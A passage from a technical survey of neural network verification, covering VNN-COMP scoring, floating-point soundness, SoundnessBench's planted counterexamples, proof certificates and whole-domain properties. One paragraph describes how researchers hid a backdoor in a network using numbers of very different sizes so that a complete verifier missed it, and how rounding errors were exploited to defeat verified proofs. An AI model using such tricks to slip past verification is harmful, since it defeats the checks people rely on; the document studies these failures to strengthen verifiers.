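König also argues that a single ranking hides the tools' different strengths. He ran eight verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each and a radius of 0.012, or about three brightness steps. For CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs and no max-pooling, at least one of the three GPU verifiers solved 2,364 of the 2,500 queries, but only 1,048 were solved by all three. Running several verifiers could therefore solve more queries than running one. On most benchmarks in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved nearly every query that its rivals solved.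 One exception was a query in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, for which only Vibecheck found a counterexample.

The equal-cost hardware rule has a similar limitation. The competition runs one query at a time, which suits a verifier that needs a whole GPU. König points out that some verifiers can run a separate query on each processor core. Such a verifier might finish thousands of queries sooner than its time on a single query suggests.

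VNN-COMP also mostly tests networks on their own, without simulating how a machine controlled by the network behaves over time. Sasaki and co-authors describe a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, that covers such combined systems. Proving that a controller gives an acceptable output in every state within a region does not by itself show that the machine will stay in that region.

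## How far a "verified" verdict can be trusted

A "verified" verdict can be misleading for three reasons. The verifier may contain a bug. Its proof may hold for exact real arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds its results. Or its method may show that violations are rare without ruling them out.

### Real-number proofs and rounded programs

Many networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Take a network that adds $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) to its input, applies a ReLU and subtracts the same number:

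$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}.$$

Suppose a program computes $y = (x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}$ in 32-bit floating point. In exact arithmetic $y$ equals $x$, so a verifier can prove that $y \ge 0.5$ for every $x$ between 0.5 and 1. But between $2^{24}$ and $2^{25}$, the 32-bit format can store only even whole numbers, so the program rounds $x + 2^{24}$ to $2^{24}$ and returns 0. The program therefore violates the property on every input in the region, even though the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.

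The order of additions also matters. Adding $2^{24}$, 1 and $-2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0 in this format, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Different processors may add the terms of a layer in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors usually matter only when a margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately created such cases by adjusting images until a complete verifier would only just report them robust. They then searched the surrounding regions and found inputs that the networks misclassified, even though the verifier had reported a proof.

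Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues designed networks in which rounding has a large effect (*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, 2021). They used numbers of very different sizes to hide a backdoor, a trigger in the input that makes the network misbehave, and the verifier missed it. Making very small random changes to the weights defeated this trick. Rounding is therefore a greater concern when the network comes from someone who might want to deceive the verifier.

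A verifier can guard against rounding errors by widening every bound slightly, as DeepPoly does. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU in 2026, so this promise may not cover all of its results.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

A counterexample seems easy to check, since anyone can run the network on it. But in 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found inputs that broke a property on one type of hardware and not on another, as Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. The first scoring required a counterexample to break the property exactly when the organisers ran it, and the second allowed a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The choice barely affected the ranking, with only fifth and sixth place changing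 hands, but it greatly affected the number of wrong answers:

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---:|---:|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that the output of the $|x|$ network is at most 1 for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. If the organisers accept inputs up to $10^{-6}$ outside the region, another tool can submit $x = 1.000001$ as a counterexample. Both results are correct, but the proof covers the original region and the counterexample lies in the slightly larger one that the tolerance allows.

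The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on the submitted input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is counted as correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that reported a proof.

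Two tools can therefore both earn points for opposite answers. On a 2026 benchmark for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN earned points for 16 counterexamples and for proofs of the other 34 properties. Vibecheck and PyRAT each earned points for 17 counterexamples, including at least one for a property that α,β-CROWN was credited with proving. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds. Using the same version of it each time makes the scoring repeatable, but a borderline case may still come out differently on another machine.

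### Guarantees that are only probabilistic

Suppose a tool tries 3,000 random inputs and none violates the property. If one input in a thousand did violate it, the chance of finding none would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. We can therefore have 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of inputs violate the property. NNV and n2v include conformal prediction, a statistical method that also gives a probabilistic guarantee. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks than their exact and approximate methods.

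Such a guarantee applies to inputs drawn at random in a stated way, but an attacker can choose the worst one. Bad inputs can be extremely rare. In a region with 25 input dimensions, a patch that covers a hundredth of the range in each dimension makes up $10^{-50}$ of the volume, so no feasible number of random samples would find it.

VNN-COMP awards full points for any "unsat" answer that no counterexample overturns, whatever method produced it, so a credited answer may still be wrong. On the safeNLP benchmark in 2025, the scoring without tolerance credited SobolBox, a sampling tool, with 795 proofs. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 properties and proved only 433 of them. If α,β-CROWN's answers were right, at least 362 of SobolBox's credited "unsat" answers were wrong. In 2026 SobolBox received no credit for proofs on this benchmark.

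### SoundnessBench and its planted counterexamples

Bugs in verifiers are hard to detect because the right answer to a difficult query is usually unknown. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the claim is accepted. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using networks trained to have known counterexamples.

They generated random inputs with random labels. For half of these inputs, they picked another point near the edge of the surrounding region and trained the network to misclassify it. Adversarial training on all the inputs made the network answer correctly wherever an attack looked. These two goals conflict, so the training needed two adjustments:

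- It gave the wrong class only a small lead at the planted point, because a large lead makes the point easier for an attack to find.
- It reused attack inputs from the last 300 rounds, because training only on the newest ones tended to undo earlier progress.

Zhou and colleagues then ran much stronger attacks and discarded every planted counterexample the attacks found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. In the two networks they examined more closely, changing each input value by less than 0.001 was on average enough to turn a planted counterexample into a correctly classified input. The other half of the inputs had no planted counterexample, so a developer could not succeed by always answering "violated".

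The benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers. On one network with average pooling, which replaces patches of values with their averages, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all nine properties with hidden counterexamples when it split neurons, and six when it split inputs. NeuralSAT wrongly verified nine when it split neurons and three when it split inputs. Both tools rely on auto_LiRPA, which produced invalid bounds without a warning when the pooling window did not move by its own width. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

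The third verifier was the 2023 version of Marabou, which returned false proofs for all ten such properties of a tanh network and 19 of the 20 for two vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how it works with the solver Gurobi but did not establish the cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers.

VNN-COMP has used versions of SoundnessBench since then. In 2025 α,β-CROWN earned points for counterexamples to all 50 properties. NeuralSAT still earned points for 12 proofs and CORA for 18 when scoring allowed no tolerance, but with the tolerance all 30 counted as wrong. In 2026 NeuralSAT had eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN had one. The published totals do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

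The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the 2026 benchmark. This may give the team an advantage, because the test works best when developers do not know where the counterexamples are.

### NNV's 190 proofs and ACT's 200

In 2025 NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 properties in the CIFAR-100 benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 100 and found counterexamples to 29. NNV's 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN's 29 counterexamples add up to 219, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 of the 200 properties. Without a tolerance, both earned points for their answers, and NNV had the highest score on the benchmark. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong, its total fell to $1{,}710 - 2{,}850 = -1{,}140$ points, and its score was zero.

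Some of NNV's proofs were almost certainly false. About 18% of the properties in this benchmark, or roughly 36 of the 200, have known counterexamples. NNV left only ten unproved, so it must have "proved" many of the false ones. The reason is unknown. NNV's developers say they choose its methods, which include conformal prediction, separately for each benchmark, but neither they nor Kaulen and colleagues say whether NNV used conformal prediction here. In 2026 NNV reported 93 proofs on the same benchmark, with no wrong answers.

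ACT's 2026 result is harder to judge. It reported proofs for all 200 properties in the vision transformer benchmark, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. All 200 properties could be true, because the designers had removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded. For the same reason, Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

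There are reasons to doubt ACT's 200 results. ACT proved far fewer properties than α,β-CROWN on the CIFAR-100 residual networks, and it gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer benchmark, but this result later turned out to be unsound. None of this shows that ACT made the same kind of mistake. Ladner and colleagues do not explain ACT's results, and ACT's developers do not mention them in their tool description. ACT did not enter SoundnessBench in 2026, and that year's version contained no transformers. Running ACT on the transformers from the original SoundnessBench would be a useful test, although passing it would not prove the 200 results correct.

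### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can support a "proved" verdict with a certificate, a record that a simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Each one contains the tree of splits and, for each leaf, a list of multipliers showing that the leaf contains no counterexample.

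Consider the earlier proof that $y$ is at most 2.5 in the two-neuron example. In the leaf where both neurons are on, $y = 2x_1$ and $x_1 \le 1$, while a counterexample would need $y > 2.5$. The certificate stores the multipliers 1, 2 and 1, which combine these conditions into

$$(y - 2x_1) + 2(x_1 - 1) + (2.5 - y) = 0.5.$$

Any counterexample would make the first term zero, the second at most zero and the third negative, so the sum would be negative. But the variables cancel and leave 0.5, so this leaf contains no counterexample. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever such a system has no solution. They can be checked using only multiplication and addition, even when finding them takes a long search. The checker must also confirm that the tree covers both sides of every split and that any bounds used in a ReLU relaxation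 are valid.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where it produced proofs in almost all cases and added little to the running time. Large searches are harder to certify because the certificate grows with the number of leaves. A certificate for the quadrotor proof, which took Clip-and-Verify about 1.1 billion subproblems, would probably need hundreds of millions of lists of multipliers.

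*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) presents a certificate format that different verifiers can produce. The certificate records the tree of neuron states, and the checker must itself prove that each leaf contains no counterexample. The certificate is therefore smaller, but the checker has to do more. In tests on 400 problems with 16 networks, the checker performed much better than earlier work.

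Some verifiers first replace a network with a smaller one whose outputs cover those of the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) split the proof certificate for this method into two parts in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. One part proves the property for the smaller network, and the other proves that the replacement was valid. They describe the work as preliminary.

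A checker can avoid rounding errors in its own arithmetic by using exact fractions. If it uses an ordinary linear programming solver to close the leaves, its verdict also depends on that solver. In either case, the verdict applies to the intended network and property only if the files describe them correctly. Errors can also arise when a tool reads the property. Ladner and colleagues report that the old VNN-COMP property format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own reader, and the readers differed in subtle ways. The version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and shared readers.

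A certificate about real numbers also does not protect against rounding in the deployed program. For the network that adds and subtracts $2^{24}$, a checker could correctly accept a certificate that $y \ge 0.5$ even though the program would return 0. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, and its organisers call requiring them a longer-term goal.

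## Properties proved over a whole input space

Most of the proofs described so far cover small changes to a single image. Verifiers can also prove that a property holds for every input a network can receive, but they have done this only for networks with few input variables or a special structure.

### Local, regional and whole-domain queries

Let $D$ be the domain, meaning the set of all inputs the network can receive. For an image classifier, $D$ contains every possible setting of the pixels, including pure noise. For a controller, it is usually a box of states (positions, speeds and angles) that the designers consider possible. The region $X$ of a query can have one of three scopes:

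- In a local query, $X$ contains the inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one given input $x_0$.
- In a regional query, $X$ is a part of $D$ that someone has described by what the inputs mean, such as "the other aircraft is straight ahead".
- In a whole-domain query, $X$ is all of $D$.

The table gives examples from VNN-COMP 2026, with the numbers of properties that α,β-CROWN proved and found to be violated.

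| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Region | Scope | Proved | Violated |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 to one image | Local | 123 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | up to 5 | A type of encounter between two aircraft | Regional, with one exception | 139 | 47 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | A ring of states around a target | Regional | 68 | 12 |
| Two-level lattice | 2 | The whole square from $-2$ to $2$ | Whole-domain | 20 | 12 |
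| cersyve | 2–6 | Every state in a bounded state space | Whole-domain | 6 | 6 |

A proof over the whole domain $D$ covers only the inputs that the designers included in $D$. If they assumed speeds of up to 5 metres per second, the proof does not cover a machine moving at 6.

### ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks advise an aircraft how to avoid another one, called the intruder. Each network takes five inputs: the distance $\rho$ to the intruder, the angle $\theta$ at which it appears, its heading $\psi$ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds, $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks of 300 neurons each, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values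 of $\tau$, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* describes the ten standard properties in words. According to property 3, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the region is

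$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \quad |\theta| \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10, \quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980, \quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960.$$

A relative heading near $\pi$ means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. If $y_1$ is the score for "clear of conflict", the verifier must prove that $\min(y_2, y_3, y_4, y_5) < y_1$ throughout this region.

Nine of the ten properties are regional. The exception, property 7, forbids one of the networks from advising a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, but that network violates it. Property 7 covers every angle and heading, every distance up to 60,760 feet, and speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second, so it is in effect a whole-domain property of that network. Property 3 covers only about one part in 40 million of the input space defined by these limits, and property 1, which concerns distant and much slower intruders, covers about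 one part in 5,000.

In 2017, verification times for these properties ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Reluplex took about 110 hours on property 1. In 2026, PyRAT proved that property on all 45 networks in one to three seconds each, not counting start-up time. Faster hardware explains part of this difference. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances of the benchmark.

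With so few inputs, even rough bounds can prove many properties if the verifier splits the region often enough. Agate, which uses only intervals and input splitting, proved 85 of the 139 true properties, while SuperSimple, which has much tighter bounds but never splits, proved 54.

Most of the 47 violations concern property 2, which says that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-rated option when the intruder is distant and much slower. MathWorks found counterexamples to it on 39 of the 45 networks. Property 3 failed on only three networks, all with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. According to MathWorks's list of settings, these networks have $\tau$ equal to 60, 80 and 100 seconds. The aircraft would therefore stay vertically separated for at least another minute, so "clear of conflict" might be reasonable advice. Katz and colleagues had checked property 3 on only some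 of the networks. A counterexample can therefore mean that the property is too broad rather than that the network is unsafe.

A single counterexample also does not show how common violations are. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation, and tests the method on ACAS Xu networks.

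### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network computes a function of the form

$$f(x) = \max_{j} \; \min_{i \in S_j} \; \ell_i(x),$$

where each $\ell_i$ is a linear function plus a constant, and each selector set $S_j$ lists some of these functions. The $|x|$ network can be written this way, since $|x| = \max(x, -x)$. The VNN-COMP networks have two inputs, up to 64 linear functions and up to 64 selector sets. The verifier has to prove that the output stays above or below a given number $a$ on the whole square.

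This structure makes the query much easier than the networks' size suggests. Each equation $\ell_i(x) = a$ describes a line, and 64 lines cut the square into at most 2,081 pieces. Inside one piece, every $\ell_i$ stays on the same side of $a$, so $f$ does too. An algorithm given the linear functions can therefore answer the query by checking one point in each piece, apart from ties, which occur only on the lines. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed the benchmark to compare such specialised algorithms with general verifiers, which are given only the weights of an ordinary network.

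### Safety certificates for controllers

A safety certificate is a function $V$ that marks out a set of states in which a machine can stay safe indefinitely. The set contains every state with $V(x) \le 0$. Suppose that a state is safe if $h(x) \le 0$, and that the controller moves the machine from $x$ to $\mathrm{next}(x)$ in one time step. The certificate is valid if every state $x$ with $V(x) \le 0$ also satisfies

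$$h(x) \le 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad V(\mathrm{next}(x)) \le 0.$$

The first condition means that every state in the set is safe. The second, called forward invariance, means that the machine cannot leave the set in one step. It therefore can never leave, so a query about a single step is enough for a guarantee with no time limit.

For example, take a machine with one state variable $x$, which the controller halves at every step, and suppose that $|x|$ must never exceed 2. The function $V(x) = |x| - 1$ is a valid certificate because it marks out the states from $-1$ to $1$, which are all safe, and from any of them the next state lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$.

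In the cersyve benchmark, $V$ is a neural network, combined with the controller and a model of the machine into one larger network. The verifier must prove both conditions for every state in a bounded state space. According to the benchmark's designers, most other benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, cover only small disturbances around data samples or part of the state space. The full collection covers nine common control tasks with two to six state variables, and the networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

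α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances in the 2026 competition, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Each task comes with a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one, so the even split may mean that only the fine-tuned ones are valid. SuperSimple found all six counterexamples but proved nothing, which suggests that the proofs needed splitting. The proofs also depend on the model of the machine. If the real machine moves differently, it may leave the set.

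The LSNC-ReLU benchmark tests a stronger requirement, which is that a controller brings a machine to a target and keeps it there. Its proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

$$V(\mathrm{next}(x)) < V(x) \quad \text{for } x \text{ other than the target}.$$

$V$ is like the height of a marble in a bowl. The system is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. A small ReLU network approximates its physics so that the only nonlinearities in the whole query are ReLUs.

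Each of the 80 instances covers a random ring of states, $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, so the queries are regional. The rings also exclude states close to the target, where $V$ is almost zero and can fall only by a tiny amount, which leaves hardly any margin for loose bounds. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 instances and found 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any, although Ladner and colleagues' benchmark table lists only 275 parameters for the network. Queries with few inputs can therefore still be hard for some verifiers.

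### Following a controller over time

If no certificate is available, a verifier can use closed-loop verification, which tracks the controller and the machine together from a set of starting states. It computes a set that contains every state the machine could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish reach properties, which hold if the machine always gets to a goal set before a deadline, from avoid properties, which hold if the machine is not in an unsafe state at any step.

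Small errors can grow quickly because the output of each step is the input to the next. For example, the machine whose state halves at every step could have a controller that outputs $u = -\tfrac12 x$ and a next state of $x + u$. If $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, a verifier that bounds $x$ and $u$ separately adds $[-1, 1]$ and $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ to get $[-\tfrac32, \tfrac32]$. After ten steps, its interval runs from about $-58$ to $58$, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

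Some existing tools analyse the network and the machine with separate methods, which works for larger networks but makes it harder to track how $x$ and $u$ depend on each other. Others write both as one mixed-integer program, which preserves this dependence but takes too long for large networks. CLIPPER, built by Akinwande and colleagues, lays out all the time steps as one graph, with a copy of the controller and of the machine's physics for each step. It passes linear bounds through the whole graph, so that terms from different steps can cancel, and splits the query if the bounds are too loose. Akinwande and colleagues report a significant improvement over earlier solvers.

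The ARCH-COMP competition indicates the usual scale of these problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks and four participating tools. In one benchmark, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car that suddenly slows down, and the tool must prove that the distance stays safe for five seconds. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and acts every tenth of a second, so the proof must cover 50 consecutive decisions. The starting speed of each car can vary by only 0.2 metres per second.

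In another benchmark, the four state variables of a cart on a spring must stay between $-2$ and $2$ for 20 seconds. Each variable can start anywhere in an interval of width 0.1, so the starting box has about one part in 2.6 million of the permitted box's volume. These queries are therefore regional and cover a limited period, whereas a valid cersyve certificate covers every starting state in its set for as long as the machine runs.

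VerticalCAS, also in ARCH-COMP, is related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses nine networks with three inputs each, and issues a new advisory every second that determines which network runs next. A proof also has to cover each of the several accelerations the pilot can choose in response.

### Comparing two inputs or two networks

Some properties concern a pair of inputs. A network is monotonic in one input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output:

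$$x'_i \ge x_i \ \text{ and } \ x'_k = x_k \text{ for all } k \ne i \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(x') \ge f(x).$$

To verify this, a tool needs two copies of the network, one for each input. Another kind of query compares two different networks on the same input, for example to prove that a network gives nearly the same outputs after its developers retrain it or store its weights with fewer digits.

Bounding the copies separately gives a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. If $x$ and $x'$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$ and differ by at most 0.1, the outputs of the $|x|$ network also differ by at most 0.1. But each output can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so separate bounds only show that the outputs differ by at most 1.

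Until recently, users had to merge the copies into one larger network to submit such a query. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that this stopped verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies. The new version of VNN-LIB, the format used for VNN-COMP properties, lets users declare that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights.

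VNN-COMP 2026 used this format for two new ACAS Xu benchmarks of 50 instances each. The first tested monotonicity. Every property was false, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV found all 50 counterexamples. This is not very surprising, since a single small dip in the output breaks monotonicity and ordinary training does nothing to prevent one. The second compared pairs of networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and found four counterexamples, while PyRAT proved 40 properties and Vibecheck proved 34. Ladner and colleagues had not received descriptions of these benchmarks when they published the results, so they do not say how much of the input space each query covers.

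### Global robustness

Local robustness has an obvious whole-domain version, which is to require that any two inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other get the same class:

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{class}(x') \qquad \text{for all } x, x' \in D.$$

No useful classifier can satisfy this. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, 255 steps can turn any image into any other, each changing every pixel value by at most one brightness level. If no step could change the class, all images would have the same class. More generally, a classifier with two classes has a decision boundary between them, and inputs just on either side of it are very close but get different classes.

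One way to repair the definition is to require robustness only where the network is confident. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and the confidence is the highest of these probabilities. If the confidence at $x$ is at least some threshold $\kappa$, every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ must get the same class as $x$. Inputs near a decision boundary normally have low confidence, so they no longer break the property.

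For example, take a classifier with one input, two classes and a score margin of $4x$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a permitted change alters the margin by at most 0.4. An input therefore keeps its class if its margin is larger than 0.4, which corresponds to a confidence of just under 60%, so the classifier is globally robust for $\kappa = 60\%$.

The result depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying both scores by 10 does not change the class of any input, but it raises the confidence threshold needed to pass the test to just over 98%. A network that is very confident everywhere can therefore fail the test even if it has the same decision boundary as a network that passes.

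Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) built a verifier for this definition in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. It joins two copies of the network, replaces softmax with an approximation that is easier to verify, and passes the result to Marabou. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, use the score margin instead of the confidence. Their verifier, VHAGaR, uses mixed-integer programming to search for the smallest margin above which no permitted change can alter the class, which is 0.4 in the example. It can stop at any time with upper and lower bounds on this margin. Both methods have to consider the whole domain twice, with far more unstable neurons than in a local query.

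The other repair is to let the classifier abstain. Two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other must then get the same class unless the classifier abstains on at least one. In the example, abstaining when $x$ lies between $-0.05$ and $0.05$ is enough, because any two inputs on opposite sides of this gap are more than 0.1 apart. A classifier that always abstains also meets this definition, so a proof is useful only together with the share of real inputs the classifier still answers correctly.

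### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) trained classifiers that abstain in this way in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. Their method doesn't need to search the input space, because it relies on a Lipschitz constant. This is a number $K$ that limits how fast a quantity can change. For a score margin $m$, it means that

$$|m(x) - m(x')| \le K \|x - x'\| \qquad \text{for all } x, x' \in D.$$

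If the margins over all rivals have this limit and the smallest margin at $x$ is $m(x)$, no change smaller than $m(x)/K$ can alter the class. In the example, $K = 4$. At $x = 0.5$ the margin is 2, so the classifier is robust there to any change smaller than 0.5. Computing the radius $m(x)/K$ takes one run of the network and one division, even for a new input. If the radius is too small, the classifier abstains.

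A valid $K$ can be computed from the weights alone. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so $K$ can be the product of the linear layers' constants. For the maximum norm, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron. This takes little computation even for a network with thousands of inputs, so these networks are an exception to the rule that whole-domain proofs need few inputs.

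However, the product can be far too large. In the $|x|$ network, the first layer has a constant of 1 and the second a constant of 2, so the product is 2, although the output never changes faster than the input. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute $|x|$, but the product is 1,024. Developers therefore limit the constants during training or design layers whose constants cannot exceed 1.

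The guarantee only bounds how fast the scores can change, so a network can misclassify an image and still have a large certified radius around it. The radius shrinks to zero at the decision boundary, as it must for any classifier.

The limit lowers accuracy because it applies everywhere. The network's output cannot change sharply in response to a small detail, even one that distinguishes two classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the standard accuracy of SortNet, which has such a limit, is about 23 percentage points below that of De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7. The two networks have different designs, so the limit may not account for the whole gap. Certified training reduces accuracy by about as much at this radius.

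A verifier can often prove more about such a network than its Lipschitz constant implies, as SDP-CROWN did for the CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons. But SDP-CROWN's proofs are local, so a user would have to run it again for every new image.

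## Why local robustness is provable where most whole-domain properties are not

Verifiers have proved local robustness for image classifiers with thousands of inputs, but nearly all of their whole-domain proofs concern networks with few inputs or a special structure. Five premises together explain most of this difference:

1. A small region leaves few unstable neurons.
2. Splitting a large region can take a number of parts that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.
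3. A local query takes the right answer from a label, while most whole-domain properties have no formula.
4. Many whole-domain properties that do have a formula are false.
5. Local proofs do not add up to a proof about the whole domain.

None of these premises makes a whole-domain proof impossible, and networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit avoid the first two.

### Small regions leave few unstable neurons

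In the two-neuron example, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both lie between 0 and 2 on the box of half-width 0.5 around $(1,0)$, so both neurons are stable and the network computes $y = 2x_1$. Linear bounds give the exact range, from 1 to 3, without splits. At half-width 0.6, both neurons are unstable, and the upper bound is 3.3 although the true maximum is 3.2. Over the original square from $-1$ to $1$, the upper bound is 3 and the true maximum is 2.

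*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) describes the same pattern for ReLU networks. If the region is a single input, every neuron is stable and linear bounds are exact. As the region grows, the number of unstable neurons rises in steps, quickly in large networks. The radius at which the first neuron becomes unstable depends on the input. Around $(0,0)$, both neurons of the example are unstable at any radius above zero.

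Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, measured the effect on MNIST networks. They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table shows two networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and one trained with their own method. Their method penalises a network if its hidden layers respond differently to an image and an altered copy, which discourages neurons from switching on or off between the two.

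| Parameters | Training | Radius | Unstable neurons | Proved robust | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 160,000 | TRADES | 0.1 | 28.0% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| | | 0.2 | 65.2% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| | | 0.3 | 93.8% | 29.4% | 93.1% |
| 1.9 million | TRADES | 0.1 | 21.6% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| | | 0.2 | 82.8% | 2.3% | 96.1% |
| | | 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| 1.9 million | Consistency | 0.1 | 7.9% | 96.6% | 97.9% |
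| | | 0.2 | 31.3% | 46.3% | 96.0% |
| | | 0.3 | 47.5% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

For the larger TRADES network, doubling the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the share of images proved robust from 94.5% to 2.3%, while accuracy under attack fell by only two points. The network probably stayed robust on most images, but the verifier could no longer prove it. The share of unstable neurons is an upper limit, because loose bounds can class stable neurons as unstable. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) also reports more unstable neurons at larger radii, on CIFAR-10 and on an artificial dataset of concentric spheres.

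The problem may lie in the training, since there is good evidence that developers can train neurons to stay stable over larger regions. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) identified the number of ReLUs that a verifier has to split as the main bottleneck of exact verification, and introduced a training penalty for unstable neurons. When Liu and colleagues combined that penalty with their own on the larger network, the share of proofs rose from 1.5% to 88.5% at radius 0.2 and from zero to 38.9% at radius 0.3. Standard accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

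But this approach cannot extend to the whole domain. If every neuron were stable over all possible inputs, the network would compute a single linear function, so a network that computes anything more complicated must have neurons that switch somewhere in the domain. Training can reduce their number, and the verifier must handle the rest by splitting. As *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out, a neuron that is unstable over a region may be stable on part of it.

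### Splitting gets harder as the number of inputs grows

Suppose a verifier divides the whole domain into cells as small as the regions in a typical local query. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and each cell has half-width 1/255, there are 128 cells along each axis and $128^d$ cells for $d$ inputs. Five inputs give about $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ cells. Clip-and-Verify needed 22 hours for a quadrotor proof with about 1.1 billion subproblems, so checking that many cells at the same rate would take about a month. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, or about $10^{6473}$ cells.

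A verifier can need less work than these counts suggest, because it need not visit every cell. If a bound proves the property over half of the domain, the verifier never divides that half. For the three-input networks that Soltanalian examined, 8,436 points were enough to find the exact maximum, while a grid of this kind would have about two million cells. A verifier can also split on whether neurons are on or off, instead of splitting the inputs. A network with 1,000 ReLU neurons has at most $2^{1000}$ on/off combinations, or about $10^{301}$, which is still too many to search in full but far fewer than $10^{6473}$.

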